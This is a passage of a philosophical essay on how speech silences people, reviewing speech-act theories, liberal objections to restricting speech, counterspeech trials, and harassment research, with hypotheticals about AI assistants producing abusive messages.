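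McGowan doesn't count this as a violation of free speech, because the speaker has communicated, but communication may not be enough. If freedom of speech includes freedom to perform illocutions, as Hornsby and Langton claim, it also matters whether the refusal succeeds. McGowan leaves open whether a hearer's false belief about authority makes a refusal fail or only makes it defective. If residents convince a council officer that the reporter isn't a real journalist, he may understand her refusal to hand over her notes and still treat it as if it had no force.

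Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) focuses instead on whether speakers are believed. Fricker uses the term "testimonial injustice" for cases where a hearer gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice about the kind of person she is. One of her examples is Tom Robinson, the black defendant in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, whose white jurors understand his testimony but won't believe it. Fricker thinks this is a more likely form of silencing than Langton's, because it can begin while hearers still treat a woman's words as speech. It may also happen without a conversation, since people don't ask for information from someone whose word they expect to discount.

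Fricker's account explains only some of the ways a speaker can be discredited. A reader who disbelieves the reporter because she is a woman does her a testimonial injustice. But a reader who disbelieves her after hearing a convincing forged recording may be unprejudiced and reasoning sensibly from the evidence he has. She still loses credibility unfairly, but the forger is responsible.

Kristie Dotson, in *Tracking Epistemic Violence, Tracking Practices of Silencing* (2011), distinguishes testimonial quieting from testimonial smothering. An audience quiets a speaker by failing to recognise her as someone who knows things. A speaker smothers her own testimony when she cuts it down to what she thinks the audience can take in, because the rest would be risky to say and the audience has shown that it won't understand.

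Dotson describes an encounter that Cassandra Byers Harvin, a black woman, had in a library. A white woman asked what she was working on. Harvin said it was about raising black sons, and the woman asked how that differed from raising white sons, in a tone that implied it didn't. Harvin pretended to be short of time and ended the conversation.

Nobody threatened Harvin, and the other woman may have left thinking they had had a pleasant chat. Smothering is hard to detect because the speaker does say something. The reporter might publish her story about the flats but leave out one paragraph on who had been pressuring her, and the article would look complete to her readers.

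### Finlayson's case for starting again

Finlayson thinks the debate over whether women suffer illocutionary disablement or perlocutionary frustration has gone on too long, and she doubts that the answer makes much difference to the women. She varies West's example to show why. Suppose the chip lets people understand the speaker but prevents them from believing her, or erases their memory of her words five minutes after she speaks. In every version, the government has stopped her from doing what she set out to do, so it would be odd if her freedom depended on which of Austin's terms applied.

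Finlayson recommends returning to MacKinnon, who regarded illocution and perlocution as two kinds of causing, one more immediate than the other. The claim is that what people say about a group shapes how others see its members, which affects what those members can say. Finlayson thinks this is clear enough without Austin. Whether pornography has this effect is an empirical question that Austin's theory can't answer.

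She is right that the label doesn't determine whether someone has lost her freedom. The distinctions are still useful for choosing a remedy. If readers mistake the reporter's denial for a parody, a verified account might solve her problem. If they know the denial is hers but think she is lying, verification won't help, and she needs evidence that the recording is fake.

### Rules that create powers

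Langton's 2026 paper, an August draft of a lecture she was due to discuss at New York University in September, approaches silencing through rules, starting from Hart's distinction between those that impose duties and those that confer powers. A law against theft forbids stealing and sets a punishment for it. The law of wills gives people a power they would not otherwise have. Someone who forgets to have his will witnessed commits no offence, but he has failed to make a will, and Hart calls the result a nullity.

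A rule that defines which acts are valid also makes other attempts void. Hart pointed out that a game has no scoring rule unless a ball that misses the goal fails to score. Langton concludes that a rule which gives some people a power also settles who lacks it. Before Britain changed its marriage laws in 2013 and 2014, the rule that allowed a man and a woman to marry made a wedding between two men void. English law similarly gave no effect to a wife's refusal of sex until the courts abandoned that principle in 1991.

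Langton extends the idea to social practices. People can promise, protest and tell each other things without a law, but she thinks these acts depend on shared rules about what counts as doing them. On this view, free speech requires both protection from bans and penalties and social conditions that give people the power to perform the speech acts that matter. Deterring speech with penalties undermines the first requirement, and illocutionary disablement undermines the second.

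This explains the voter and the same-sex couple well. It fits the actor less well, because he has the power to warn people and just can't use it in the theatre. Langton allows for this by adding that something may block a power that a speaker has, but then the explanation is the obstacle rather than the rule. She also acknowledges that her argument still lacks an important part, an account of the social rules behind ordinary communication, which free speech has traditionally protected. Nor has she settled who is responsible for creating those rules.

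In the paper, Langton suggests that lies, and talk by people who don't care what is true, can wear away the practices that make it possible to tell anyone anything. Earlier versions of the argument leave out this kind of damage, which would harm speakers in general, including those nobody had targeted. She lists "machines, robot algorithms" alongside corporations and political parties as agents whose speech can damage democracy, but she doesn't explain how a machine comes to be a speaker.

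### When a machine writes the words

When a resident uses an assistant to write 200 messages telling the reporter to quit, the resident is the most plausible speaker, because he wants her to read them and recognise that they tell her to go. It is doubtful that the assistant has the kind of intentions Grice described, but the argument doesn't require it to. A man who hires a ghostwriter to produce threats has still threatened someone. An automated account that writes and posts messages no person has read is a harder case, because its owner may have intended a campaign but none of its sentences.

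There is a similar dispute over films and books. Jennifer Saul objected to Langton that only a particular showing or viewing of a pornographic work can be a speech act, not the work itself. Friedrich (2020), in *Pornography and Other Recorded Speech Acts*, replies that recorded content has illocutionary force beyond any single viewing or reading. If Saul is right, a page of insults on the resident's screen does nothing to the reporter until the resident sends it. A company's assistant has to accept or refuse the resident's request before that speech act exists, so the company would have to judge the text by its likely use.

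The reporter's loss doesn't depend on who the speaker is. West's brain chip destroys people's ability to communicate even though it isn't speech. Who is speaking matters more for the free speech claim weighed against the reporter's. If a person is speaking through the assistant, stopping the output may limit his freedom of speech, but that claim is weaker when a program posts comments that nobody wrote or read.

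An assistant doesn't need authority to help with the resident's messages, which carry only whatever standing he has. But people also ask assistants what other people's words mean, and an assistant might acquire authority by answering, much as Langton's quack doctor does. Suppose the editor asks one to summarise the dispute, and it describes the reporter's sarcastic denial as a partial admission. If he accepts this description, he will treat her as having admitted something. Other readers who ask the same assistant may get the same mistake. The pornography debate has no close parallel, because pornographers don't report what a woman said to the person she was addressing.

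*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, by Corvi, Washington and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2025), applies Austin's theory directly to AI outputs. The team wanted to measure how language systems stereotype, demean or erase social groups, and found that earlier work often used "harm" for both what a system does and what results. They therefore treat a system's behaviour as an illocutionary act and the harm as its perlocutionary effect.

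This allows Corvi and colleagues to sort outputs by reading them. Their list includes stigmatising a group as dangerous, threatening to exclude it and denying that it exists. Su Lin Blodgett had earlier put a lack of public participation in the same list as stereotyping, but Corvi and colleagues classify it as an effect and conclude that nobody can measure it from outputs alone. They recommend studying how people behave over time under different experimental conditions.

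This division of labour is useful for a content policy because reviewers can check whether a message to the reporter contains a threat, but they can't tell from the message whether she will stop writing. The framework has limits when applied to silencing, though. It covers attacks on people as members of social groups, so 200 messages about one reporter's dull prose might match none of its patterns. It also focuses on whether a type of output occurs and sets aside how outputs are distributed, which is what matters in a flood of messages. Finally, it uses speech-act terms because they are useful for measurement, which doesn't settle whether a machine can really threaten anyone.

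### Which account fits which kind of silencing

MacKinnon's strongest claim, that certain speech is itself an act of silencing, still lacks a convincing explanation of where such speech gets its authority. Langton's 1993 argument is most defensible in Maitra's version, as a claim about communication. That version explains illocutionary disablement when hearers misunderstand the speaker, as when they mistake her denial for one of many parodies. McGowan's account works better when hearers understand her but think she has no standing. Langton's newer account of rules explains more than either when a law or settled practice denies her the power altogether.

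We can explain deterrence without a theory of uptake. Langton's comparison with penal laws covers some cases, and Dotson's concept of smothering explains how people come to hold back when nobody has threatened them. Fricker and Dotson both explain discrediting that results from prejudice. To explain how forgery discredits speakers, we need only observe that false evidence misleads reasonable people.

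Crowding out doesn't fit any of these accounts well. Maitra might count an unread letter to the council as failed communication, but the officer who never got to it hasn't misunderstood its writer or formed a low opinion of her. Wyatt's comparison with loud music comes closest, and it applies both to words nobody hears and to intentions nobody recognises.

Removing a speaker from a platform is different again, because a moderator who suspends the reporter's account may understand everything she has written. Whether the reporter had a claim to that account, or the letter-writer to the officer's attention, depends on what people may fairly expect from platforms and audiences. A theory of speech acts can't determine that.

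## If speech does silence people, why do liberals still object to restricting it?

In 1985 a US federal appeals court struck down the law that MacKinnon and Andrea Dworkin had drafted for Indianapolis, even though it accepted their account of what pornography does to women. Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that depictions of subordination tend to perpetuate it, and that this "simply demonstrates the power of pornography as speech". His acceptance may have been a formality, though the law would have fallen either way. In a 1994 exchange of letters in The New York Review of Books, MacKinnon quoted the passage as a finding, but Ronald Dworkin (no relation to Andrea) pointed to a footnote in which Easterbrook said that the studies conflicted and that judges had to defer to the legislature on such questions.

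Liberals can likewise grant that threats, smears and floods of messages drive people out of public discussion, and still oppose restrictions. "Liberal" here means anyone who thinks a government needs a strong reason, usually preventing harm to others, before it limits what adults may do.

### No right to a sympathetic hearing

Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, thought the silencing argument confused negative liberty, which is freedom from interference by other people, with positive liberty, which also requires the means and circumstances to act. In his 1991 essay *Liberty and Pornography*, he recalled Isaiah Berlin's warning that we gain nothing by treating the conditions of liberty as liberty itself.

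According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pornography and Censorship*, Ronald Dworkin objected in 1993 that MacKinnon's argument required a right to "circumstances that encourage one to speak", as well as a right to have other people understand and respect the speaker's meaning. He thought no society could enforce either. Many Americans ridicule creationists and flat-earthers, which must discourage some of them from speaking. If ridicule violated their freedom of speech, creationists could ask the state to ban books about evolution.

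Dworkin (1994) gave a deeper reason in *A new map of censorship*. He argued that a majority may force its laws on people who hate them only if those people had a fair chance to influence the outcome, by speaking as well as voting. Because laws also grow out of a community's tastes, jokes and prejudices, that chance has to include crude and offensive expression. A government that bans a bigot from expressing his views therefore loses the moral right to make him obey a law against discrimination. Dworkin supported such laws and wanted governments to enforce them in employment, housing and the courts, but he objected to intervening "further upstream", where people form the opinions that later become law.

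On this view, if the town's mockery persuades the small-town reporter to give up, she has suffered something unpleasant, but nobody has violated her right to free speech. The argument is about governments, though. An AI company doesn't make laws that the residents have to obey, so it can't lose democratic legitimacy by declining to write their jokes, whether or not its refusal counts as censorship.

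Dworkin conceded that a society in which only the rich and powerful can reach the media may lack genuine free speech, and that free speech may require more than the absence of legal censorship. He wanted to find other ways to give people without money or influence a real chance to be heard. But he rejected a guarantee of "sympathetic or even competent understanding", which he thought would permit regulation on a massive scale.

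Caroline West, who devised the brain-chip example, replied in *The Free Speech Argument Against Pornography* (2003). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she defends a right not to have other people's actions prevent speakers from communicating with those who might wish to hear them. Such actions are a form of interference, which negative liberty is supposed to rule out.

Hornsby and Langton reply in much the same way. They ask that hearers be able to recognise what a speaker is doing, not that they agree or sympathise. Dworkin's creationists already have this recognition, because their critics understand them and think they are wrong.

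I think the reply rebuts the charge of confusion, but it protects fewer speakers than MacKinnon wanted. It covers a woman whose hearers can't recognise her refusal, and it could easily cover a reporter who stops writing because someone has threatened her, but not one who stops because people laugh at her.

Davies, in *A liberal anti-porn feminism?*, raises a different problem for West, Hornsby and Langton, who present their argument as one that liberals should accept. Women also make pornography. In 1984 Nan Kinney and Debi Sundahl started *On Our Backs*, a sexually explicit magazine by and for lesbians. Some of its stories involved coercion and humiliation, which the proposed laws targeted. It also ran articles on AIDS that nurses used to teach safe sex, and it reached readers in places violently hostile to lesbians. Restricting such material to protect women's speech would therefore limit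 what these women could publish.

Davies concludes that the argument is either partly self-defeating or not really liberal. MacKinnon can avoid the first problem by denying that women who make pornography are acting autonomously, but he thinks a liberal can't say that without giving up an important commitment. A defender could answer that a partly self-defeating law may still protect more speech than it prevents, but she would then have to compare the two and decide whose speech matters more.

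### Listeners who can judge for themselves

A second liberal tradition defends speech for its value to the audience. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that suppressing an opinion robs everyone who might have learnt from it, including those who would have rejected it and understood their own view better. *Free Speech and Pornography* (Koppelman, 2007) notes that most classic defences of free speech, from Milton's to Mill's, focus on such collective benefits.

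Dworkin doubted that this was enough, and saw little historical reason to expect racist speech to contribute to its own refutation. He had also argued in 1981 that the principle of restricting only what harms others doesn't by itself protect pornography, except in a version too strong to accept. Liberals therefore still have to explain why harm done through speech is special.

In 1972 the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued that people who regard themselves as autonomous decide for themselves what to believe and which reasons to act on, so they could not accept a government that made those decisions for them. He concluded that a restriction on speech can't be justified by the harm of hearers coming to hold false beliefs, or by the harm of what they go on to do because the speech convinced them it was worth doing. Easterbrook reasoned similarly when he said pornography's effects all depend on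 "mental intermediation", meaning they pass through the viewer's mind.

Speakers also have an interest in free speech. *Democracy, Sex and the First Amendment* (Weinstein, 2007) discusses Scanlon's idea of "informal politics", in which people try to change a society's habits and attitudes without passing a law. Scanlon thought some pornographers do this by trying to influence sexual mores. Weinstein agrees that this makes some uses of hardcore pornography central to free speech, but denies that this argument protects all of them.

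In practice, then, a restriction must not rest on the ideas a message conveys. If the resident's column convinces readers that the reporter is lazy, they may stop reading her. They would be acting on their own judgement of his argument, and an assistant that refused to help him because she might lose readers would be treating them as unfit to judge.

By contrast, someone who threatens a reporter with "drop the story or we'll come to your house" is changing what will happen to her if she carries on, not offering her an idea to consider. A rule against threats can apply equally to people who want the flats and people who don't, without anyone having to decide which side is right. The same goes for mobbing, in which many people, or one person posing as many, converge on a single target.

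Mill made a similar distinction. He thought a newspaper should be free to print that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the authorities could punish someone for voicing the same opinion to an excited mob outside a corn dealer's house.

Mill also knew that abuse can silence people without threatening them. Near the end of his chapter on discussion, he wrote that unrestrained abuse from the side of prevailing opinion deters people from expressing the contrary view. He still thought the law had no business restraining such abuse, and wanted public opinion to condemn it instead. So he accepted much of what the theorists of silencing say about deterrence but disagreed with some of them about the remedy.

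A rule that ignores viewpoint can deal with threats, mobbing and heckling. It has more trouble with discrediting and illocutionary disablement, because both depend on what hearers come to think of the speaker. Even there, respect for listeners doesn't require protecting everything. Readers who hear a forged recording of the reporter can't judge her properly, because the recording is false evidence about who spoke. Taken literally, Scanlon's 1972 principle would protect even the forger, because he acts by producing a false belief. Scanlon later abandoned the principle as too rigid. A rule against forgery can still be neutral about ideas, because it concerns whose words they are.

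### When everyone claims to have been silenced

Suppose the town council adopted a rule against silencing. The reporter could complain about the 200 messages. The developer could complain that "No flats" posters in every window make his supporters afraid to speak up. An objector could complain that the reporter's articles make objectors look like cranks, so nobody takes their letters seriously. All three might be sincere, but the council would have to choose among them, and if it wanted the flats, it might find the developer's complaint the most convincing.

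Nadine Strossen, a law professor who then led the American Civil Liberties Union, made this case against MacKinnon as a feminist. In *A Feminist Critique*, Strossen (1993) argued that censorship would strengthen the religious right, whose agenda would curtail women's rights. She added that it would harm women in the sex industry and, by weakening free speech, deprive feminists of one of their best tools.

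Opponents of restriction often cite Canada. In 1992 its Supreme Court interpreted the country's obscenity law as a protection against harm to women, as MacKinnon had supported. Ronald Dworkin wrote in 1994 that conservative moralists had used the law to ban gay and lesbian literature, a book on racial injustice by bell hooks and, for a time, some of Andrea Dworkin's own work. A review of MacKinnon's *Only Words* in The Independent reported that lesbian feminist writing was among the first material seized.

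Canadian customs officers had been stopping gay and lesbian books at the border for years before 1992, so the example is weaker evidence about the new interpretation than it looks. But that history supports Strossen's more general point, because officials who already disliked certain books kept seizing them even under a legal test meant to protect women.

MacKinnon would deny that every side can make the same claim. *Only Words* proposes that the working definition of censorship has shifted from governments silencing the powerless to "powerful people violating powerless people into silence". A creationist whom scientists mock wouldn't qualify merely because he felt discouraged. Fewer people can claim to be silenced under this definition, but somebody still has to decide who is powerful. The reporter has a newspaper behind her, while the resident has an AI assistant that can write 200 messages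 to her one inbox in a morning.

Owen Fiss, a Yale law professor, gave a fuller reply in *The Irony of Free Speech* (1996). He argued that a state can be a friend of free speech as well as its enemy. Some speakers keep others out of a debate by intimidating, discrediting or far outspending them. When a state restrains those speakers, Fiss thought, it may be acting like a chairman who enforces rules of order. The purpose is to let the public hear all sides before it decides, and the chairman doesn't have to think the people who were kept out are right.

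American courts have resisted this idea. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the US Supreme Court struck down limits on campaign spending and described restricting some people's speech to enhance the relative voice of others as "wholly foreign to the First Amendment". Fiss answered, in a point that is hard to deny, that doing nothing also favours somebody, usually whoever has the most money or the fewest scruples. If the council stays out of the bus depot dispute, it leaves the outcome to whoever has the most time and shows the least restraint.

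The comparison with a meeting has limits, however. A meeting has an agenda, a list of speakers and a finishing time, so the chairman can tell who hasn't had a turn, but nobody has such a list for a whole society. Fiss's case is most convincing for rules that don't require this knowledge. A three-minute limit for each speaker widens a debate without the chairman having to judge who has been silenced, and it applies to his friends too. A rule against "speech that silences others" would require him to make that judgment every time, which is the discretion Strossen feared.

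### Answering speech with more speech

Many liberals think more speech is a better remedy than restriction. In 1927 US Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that, if there is time to expose falsehoods through discussion, the remedy is "more speech, not enforced silence". Feminists who dislike both pornography and censorship have similarly recommended education, protest, picketing and satire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that governments have mostly left this work to private individuals, though they could run public campaigns without restricting anyone.

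Counterspeech, or speech that answers or blocks harmful speech, can correct a falsehood, shame an attacker, or make him think about the person he is attacking. It can also show onlookers that most people don't share his views, and show the target that she has support. Langton describes another use, which she calls blocking. Speakers often take a claim for granted instead of stating it, and the claim becomes accepted if nobody objects. If someone posts that even the reporter managed to spell the mayor's name this week, another resident can ask what he means by "even", which forces him to defend the insult or drop it.

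But silenced people can't supply more speech. A woman who is afraid to post will also be afraid to reply. If readers take the reporter's denial for a parody, they may take her second denial for another one. Readers who don't believe her won't believe her when she says she is honest. A reply at the bottom of a pile of 3,000 letters is no more use than the original letter, and someone whose account a platform has suspended can't reply there at all. Brandeis's own condition may also not be met, since a consultation may close before anyone has exposed the false claims made in it.

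Even people who can reply face the emotional burden of regularly confronting hostility and the risk of retaliation, according to Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) in *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*. *Perceiving and Countering Hate* (2024) cites earlier research which found that the difficulty of writing a suitable reply affects whether people try.

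Other people can speak up on a target's behalf, and they may have more success than the target would. In a 2017 experiment, the political scientist Kevin Munger used bots to rebuke white men who had directed a racist slur at others on Twitter. The rebuke clearly reduced their use of the slur when the bot posed as a white man with many followers, but it had less effect when the bot posed as a black man.

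AI assistants could make it easy for third parties to reply to every attack. That would answer the objection only if such replies help silenced people speak again.

### What the trials measured

Researchers have run several randomised trials of counterspeech on social media, mostly against hostility towards ethnic minorities and migrants. *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech* (Hangartner et al., 2021) reports a trial with 1,350 Twitter users who had posted racist or xenophobic messages. Three groups each received a different kind of reply, which appealed to empathy, warned of consequences or made a joke, and a fourth group received no reply. Only the appeal to empathy had consistent effects, and they were small. It increased deletions of the original post by 0.2 standard deviations and reduced new xenophobic posts over the next four weeks by 0.1 standard deviations.

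Some of the same researchers later compared different ways of appealing to empathy. Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups*, randomly assigned replies from human-operated accounts to the senders of 2,102 xenophobic tweets in the United States. Three kinds of message asked the sender to see things from a minority's side, for instance by remembering a time when someone had attacked them online. A fourth only expressed disapproval.

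Senders deleted 8.7% of the tweets that received one of the three perspective messages, compared with 5.1% of those that received no reply. The messages helped, but most senders still left the tweet up. Average likes were also lower, at about 0.9 compared with 2.0, which suggests that the replies discouraged onlookers too. But the researchers counted deleted tweets as having no likes, so the deletions explain part of the difference, and it was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for testing several outcomes. They found no clear reduction in the senders' later xenophobic posts. Of the 418 answers that senders wrote, 13 were apologetic, while 180 repeated the hostility or attacked the account that had replied.

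Trials of AI-written replies have had more mixed results. In *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech* (2023), Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues posted 753 such replies under tweets that attacked Ukrainian refugees in Poland. Among tweets with at least ten views, those that received a reply got more than 20% less engagement than similar tweets left alone. This may mean that fewer people endorsed the attacks, but it doesn't show whether any refugee felt more able to post.

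*Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech* (Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel, 2024) reports the largest of these trials, with 2,664 users of X who had posted hateful messages in June and July 2024. Some received a standard reply a person had written in advance, and others received one that Meta's Llama 3 had tailored to their post. Each reply either appealed to empathy or warned of consequences. A control group received no reply. The researchers then followed the users for two weeks.

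| Reply received | Users who deleted the post | Hateful posts in the next two weeks | Change in toxicity of posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 9.1 | +3.4% |
| Standard, empathy | 3.9% | 9.2 | +3.0% |
| Standard, warning | 7.7% | 8.0 | +1.9% |
| AI-written, empathy | 3.7% | 8.2 | +9.7% |
| AI-written, warning | 5.2% | 9.2 | +4.5% |

The standard warning was the only reply that clearly reduced hateful posting, by about one post in nine. Users who received the AI-written appeal to empathy were less likely than the control group to delete their original post. No reply produced a statistically significant difference in toxicity compared with the control group. The trial tested four kinds of reply on three outcomes, so one or two apparent effects could easily be due to chance. It is therefore better evidence that tailored replies achieved little than that they did harm.

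It also conflicts with the 2021 result, although its standard messages drew on that study. Bär and colleagues suggest that X had become more hostile between the two studies. Llama 3 is also much weaker than the models available in late 2026, and a stronger model might write more effective messages. But the tailored messages may have failed for another reason, such as users recognising that a machine had written them.

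Neither of the two 2026 studies tested behaviour on a real platform. Cima and colleagues generated replies to toxic comments from political communities on Reddit, using 36 configurations of an older model, Llama 2. In a pre-registered experiment, people recruited online found the replies more adequate and persuasive when the model had seen the conversation and the toxic user's past comments. Several other kinds of tailoring made the replies worse. The experiment doesn't show whether the users who wrote the toxic comments would have changed their behaviour.

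In *Echoes of Norms*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring silence. They recruited people who opposed hate speech but usually stayed quiet in public discussions. Each participant read eight hateful posts, saw a chatbot answer each one in a different style, and reported before and after how confident and willing they were to join in. The effects were subtle and mixed. Good replies encouraged some participants, while others felt that the chatbot had already spoken for them. Poor replies put some people off and prompted others to step in and do better.

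These participants were bystanders who reported what they might do. None of the trials measured whether the people under attack went back to speaking. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) observes that most studies in the field use the attackers' level of hate speech as their main outcome. A suitable trial would randomly assign replies to attacks on particular people, then compare how much those people posted over the following month. Researchers would need to watch for harm, because a reply can bring an attacker back with another hateful post, as *Echoes of Discord* (2025) describes, and the target may well read it.

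*Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* analysed more than 130,000 discussions on German Twitter from 2015 onward. Hate was lowest after people stated an opinion without insulting anyone, even if they offered no facts. Ordinary users can easily do this. But the study was observational, and people may be more likely to state plain opinions in discussions that are already calmer.

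The claim that more speech remedies silencing is therefore mostly untested. Counterspeech has sometimes made attackers behave slightly better. But if each of a reporter's forty attackers sent one-ninth fewer messages, she would still face most of the abuse, and nobody has shown that such a reduction would be enough to bring her back.

### Limits that liberals already accept

Few liberals think people should be allowed to say anything at all. Legal limits on threats, stalking, defamation and impersonation are widely accepted, although countries define these acts differently. Dworkin distinguished distributing pornography, which he defended, from using it to sexually harass someone. Each of these limits also prevents some silencing, whatever its official purpose.

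*Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) shows how threats and stalking can silence a speaker. Over two years, Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a local singer he had never met. She blocked him repeatedly, but he opened new accounts. She became afraid to walk alone and cancelled some of her performances. A Colorado court convicted him of stalking, but the US Supreme Court set the conviction aside, holding that the state had to show he was at least reckless about whether she would find his messages threatening. The justices weighed the harm that threats do against the risk that a lower standard would frighten other people out of lawful speech.

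Stalking laws usually apply to a pattern of conduct by one person. A resident who sends the reporter all 200 messages may have engaged in such a pattern even if none of the messages contains a threat, but 200 residents who send one each probably have not. An AI assistant that writes in 200 voices lets one resident make his messages look as if they came from 200 people.

Defamation law covers discrediting when it involves a false and damaging statement of fact. The faked recording and the invented abuse reports might well qualify. But if an American court treated the reporter as a public figure, she would have to prove that the person responsible knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. The Supreme Court created that requirement in 1964, at first only for public officials, partly because fear of lawsuits was silencing newspapers. Defamation law generally doesn't cover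 insults, honest opinions, or accurate complaints that get someone suspended.

Limits on impersonation also cover the faked recording, and could cover comments that a campaigner submits in the names of real townspeople. They fit comments from invented townspeople less well, because the campaigner hasn't taken anyone's identity. They usually don't cover the fifty comic denials if a reasonable reader would recognise them as parody, so most illocutionary disablement remains lawful.

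Crowding out is also almost entirely lawful, and the landlord with his 3,000 signed letters breaks none of these limits. The older liberal answer to him is the chairman's three-minute limit. A council can adopt a rule like that for its own consultation, but nobody can apply one to public debate.

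## Does harassment drive people out of public discussion, and what does AI add?

Many people who face online abuse say they post less because of it, and some behavioral studies suggest the same. Showing that the abuse caused the change is harder, because people also leave discussions for other reasons. Hardly anyone has measured whether AI makes the problem worse, although it makes abuse easier to produce.

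A company could accept one of these claims without the others. Reporters may say they have gone quiet, but that doesn't show that fewer hostile messages would have kept them talking. Even if fewer messages would have helped, an assistant's refusal to write them might make little difference, because abusers have always written their own insults.

### What people under attack report

Some of the most quoted recent figures come from a late 2025 survey of human rights defenders, activists, journalists and writers by UN Women, the United Nations agency for gender equality, with UNESCO and the International Center for Journalists. *Tipping point* (Posetti, Hellmueller and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 641 women and reported that 70% had experienced online violence in the course of their work. It defines online violence broadly, to include harassment, threats, surveillance, the publication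 of private details and gendered disinformation.

A second report with the same title, by Posetti, Williams and colleagues (2026), covers how the women responded. When asked to tick every reaction to online violence that applied to them, 41% ticked self-censoring on social media and 19% ticked self-censoring at work. These answers don't distinguish a woman who dropped one joke from a woman who dropped an investigation. Neither report gives a figure for women who left their profession, but one journalist wrote that she had resigned in December 2023 and was living on rice porridge.

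The sample limits what these percentages can show. The organisers sent the survey through their own networks and let it spread from one contact to the next. Of the 1,588 people who gave valid answers to the opening question, only 874 finished the key questions. The figures may be too high, because people who have suffered abuse have more reason to complete fifty questions about it, or too low, because women who have given up public life are less likely to be on a journalists' mailing list. Nobody knows which effect is larger, and the researchers describe the results as "not generalizable". That warning tends to be left out of public debate. For example, a Jamaica Gleaner column, *Online abuse driving women away from public life* (2026), reported simply that four in ten women in public roles censor themselves.

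The survey repeated questions from one that UNESCO and the International Center for Journalists ran in 2020. Among women journalists, self-censorship on social media rose from 30% of 714 respondents to 45% of 351. Neither group was a random sample; if both had been, the difference would be too large to be chance. The share of women journalists who had experienced online violence hardly changed over the same period, from 73% to 75%. Self-censorship may have risen because the abuse became more severe, or the later survey may have reached women whom abuse had affected more.

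Studies of politicians suggest a similar pattern. *Online Misogyny Against Female Candidates in the 2022 Brazilian Elections* (Koch, Ghawi and colleagues, 2024) describes a survey of Swedish members of parliament in which more women than men said they had cut back their posts or censored themselves to avoid abuse. A survey of sitting members can't include people who stayed out of parliament because of abuse. Research in Canada partly avoided this problem by also interviewing people who had considered running for office or had refused to. It found that abuse had deterred some women from entering politics or staying in it.

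### Does the abuse cause the withdrawal?

The best behavioural evidence comes from Wikipedia, which keeps a public record of almost everything its volunteer editors do. *Toxic comments are associated with reduced activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia* (Smirnov, Oprea and Strohmaier, 2023) analysed all 57 million comments on the personal talk pages of 8.5 million editors in six languages. The study used software to identify toxic comments, then counted the days on which each recipient made at least one edit in the 100 days before and the 100 days after the comment.

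Editors may become less active after any comment, or as time passes. The researchers therefore compared recipients of toxic comments with editors who had been equally active but had received a civil comment. If a recipient goes from 20 active days to 18 while similar editors go from 20 to 19, the estimated loss is one day, not two. A toxic comment was associated with a loss of about 1.2 active days on the English edition, 1.9 on the French and 0.3 on the Italian.

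The loss of one day in a hundred is an average, and editors differed widely. Many carried on as before, some took a break, and others never came back. Newcomers were especially vulnerable. Those who received a toxic comment after their first or second edit were 1.8 times less likely to continue than other newcomers. When the researchers simulated every newcomer receiving such a comment, the number of active editors fell substantially.

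None of this proves that the comments caused the losses. An editor in a bitter dispute over an article may be insulted but leave because he lost the dispute. The researchers acknowledge this problem, and before publication they softened the verb in their preprint's title, *Toxic comments reduce the activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia*. More severe comments went with larger losses, as they would if the comments caused them, but more severe disputes would probably produce the same pattern. Still, some editors say in surveys that harassment made them stop, so it is reasonable to think the comments explain part of the loss.

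Koch and colleagues looked for the same effect among 445 women who stood in Brazil's 2022 elections. They used software to pick out about 264,000 misogynistic tweets from a collection of 10 million, then studied the 143 candidates who received at least five such tweets a week. When abuse of a candidate was one standard deviation higher in one week, the number of tweets she posted the next week was about 0.3 standard deviations lower.

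That result is weaker than it looks because, before estimating it, the researchers removed every week in which a candidate had received little abuse and then posted little. All the remaining weeks that followed little abuse would therefore be busy ones, while those that followed heavy abuse would include both busy and quiet ones. Posting would then seem to fall after abuse even if abuse had no effect on it. The study would be more convincing if the same pattern appeared across all the weeks.

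Research on Italian mayors gives better evidence about who gets attacked than about whether attacks make people quit. *Attacking Women or their Policies?*, by Daniele, Dipoppa and Pulejo, compares women and men who narrowly won election, since the winner's gender in a close race is nearly a matter of luck. The women were three times more likely to face attacks, which included threats as well as physical violence. In a VoxEU summary, the researchers add that women mayors usually run again as often as men, but that those who had been attacked were significantly less likely to. The attacks may not be the cause, because luck didn't decide which women suffered them. A mayor who was already struggling might have attracted more hostility and also had less reason to run again.

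People also withdraw for reasons other than fear. *Technology-Facilitated Gender-Based Violence Against Politically Active Women*, a systematic review, found reports of isolation in 17 studies and of shame or lost confidence in eight. One activist said hostile comments had made her think, "Maybe I shouldn't have said anything at all." Comments can cause this kind of self-doubt even when they contain no threat.

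Some people respond to harassment by speaking more. In *Women are less comfortable expressing opinions online than men*, Stevens, Enock and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,992 British adults in June 2023, using a sample that matched the population by age, gender and ethnicity. Of these, 48% said something online had left them feeling sad or low, but 22% said an online experience had made them keener to use social media to argue for a cause or educate others. The question wasn't specifically about abuse, so it can't show how many targets responded by speaking more. But the result suggests why averages can mislead. If ten residents stop writing about the bus depot and another writes ten times as much, the number of posts stays about the same even though fewer people are taking part.

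### What AI changes for the abuser

Someone who wanted to drive the small-town reporter off her story once had to write the abuse himself or recruit others to write it. Either took effort, and most people eventually get bored. With an AI assistant, he can produce 200 messages with little more effort than one, and he doesn't have to stay angry while it writes them.

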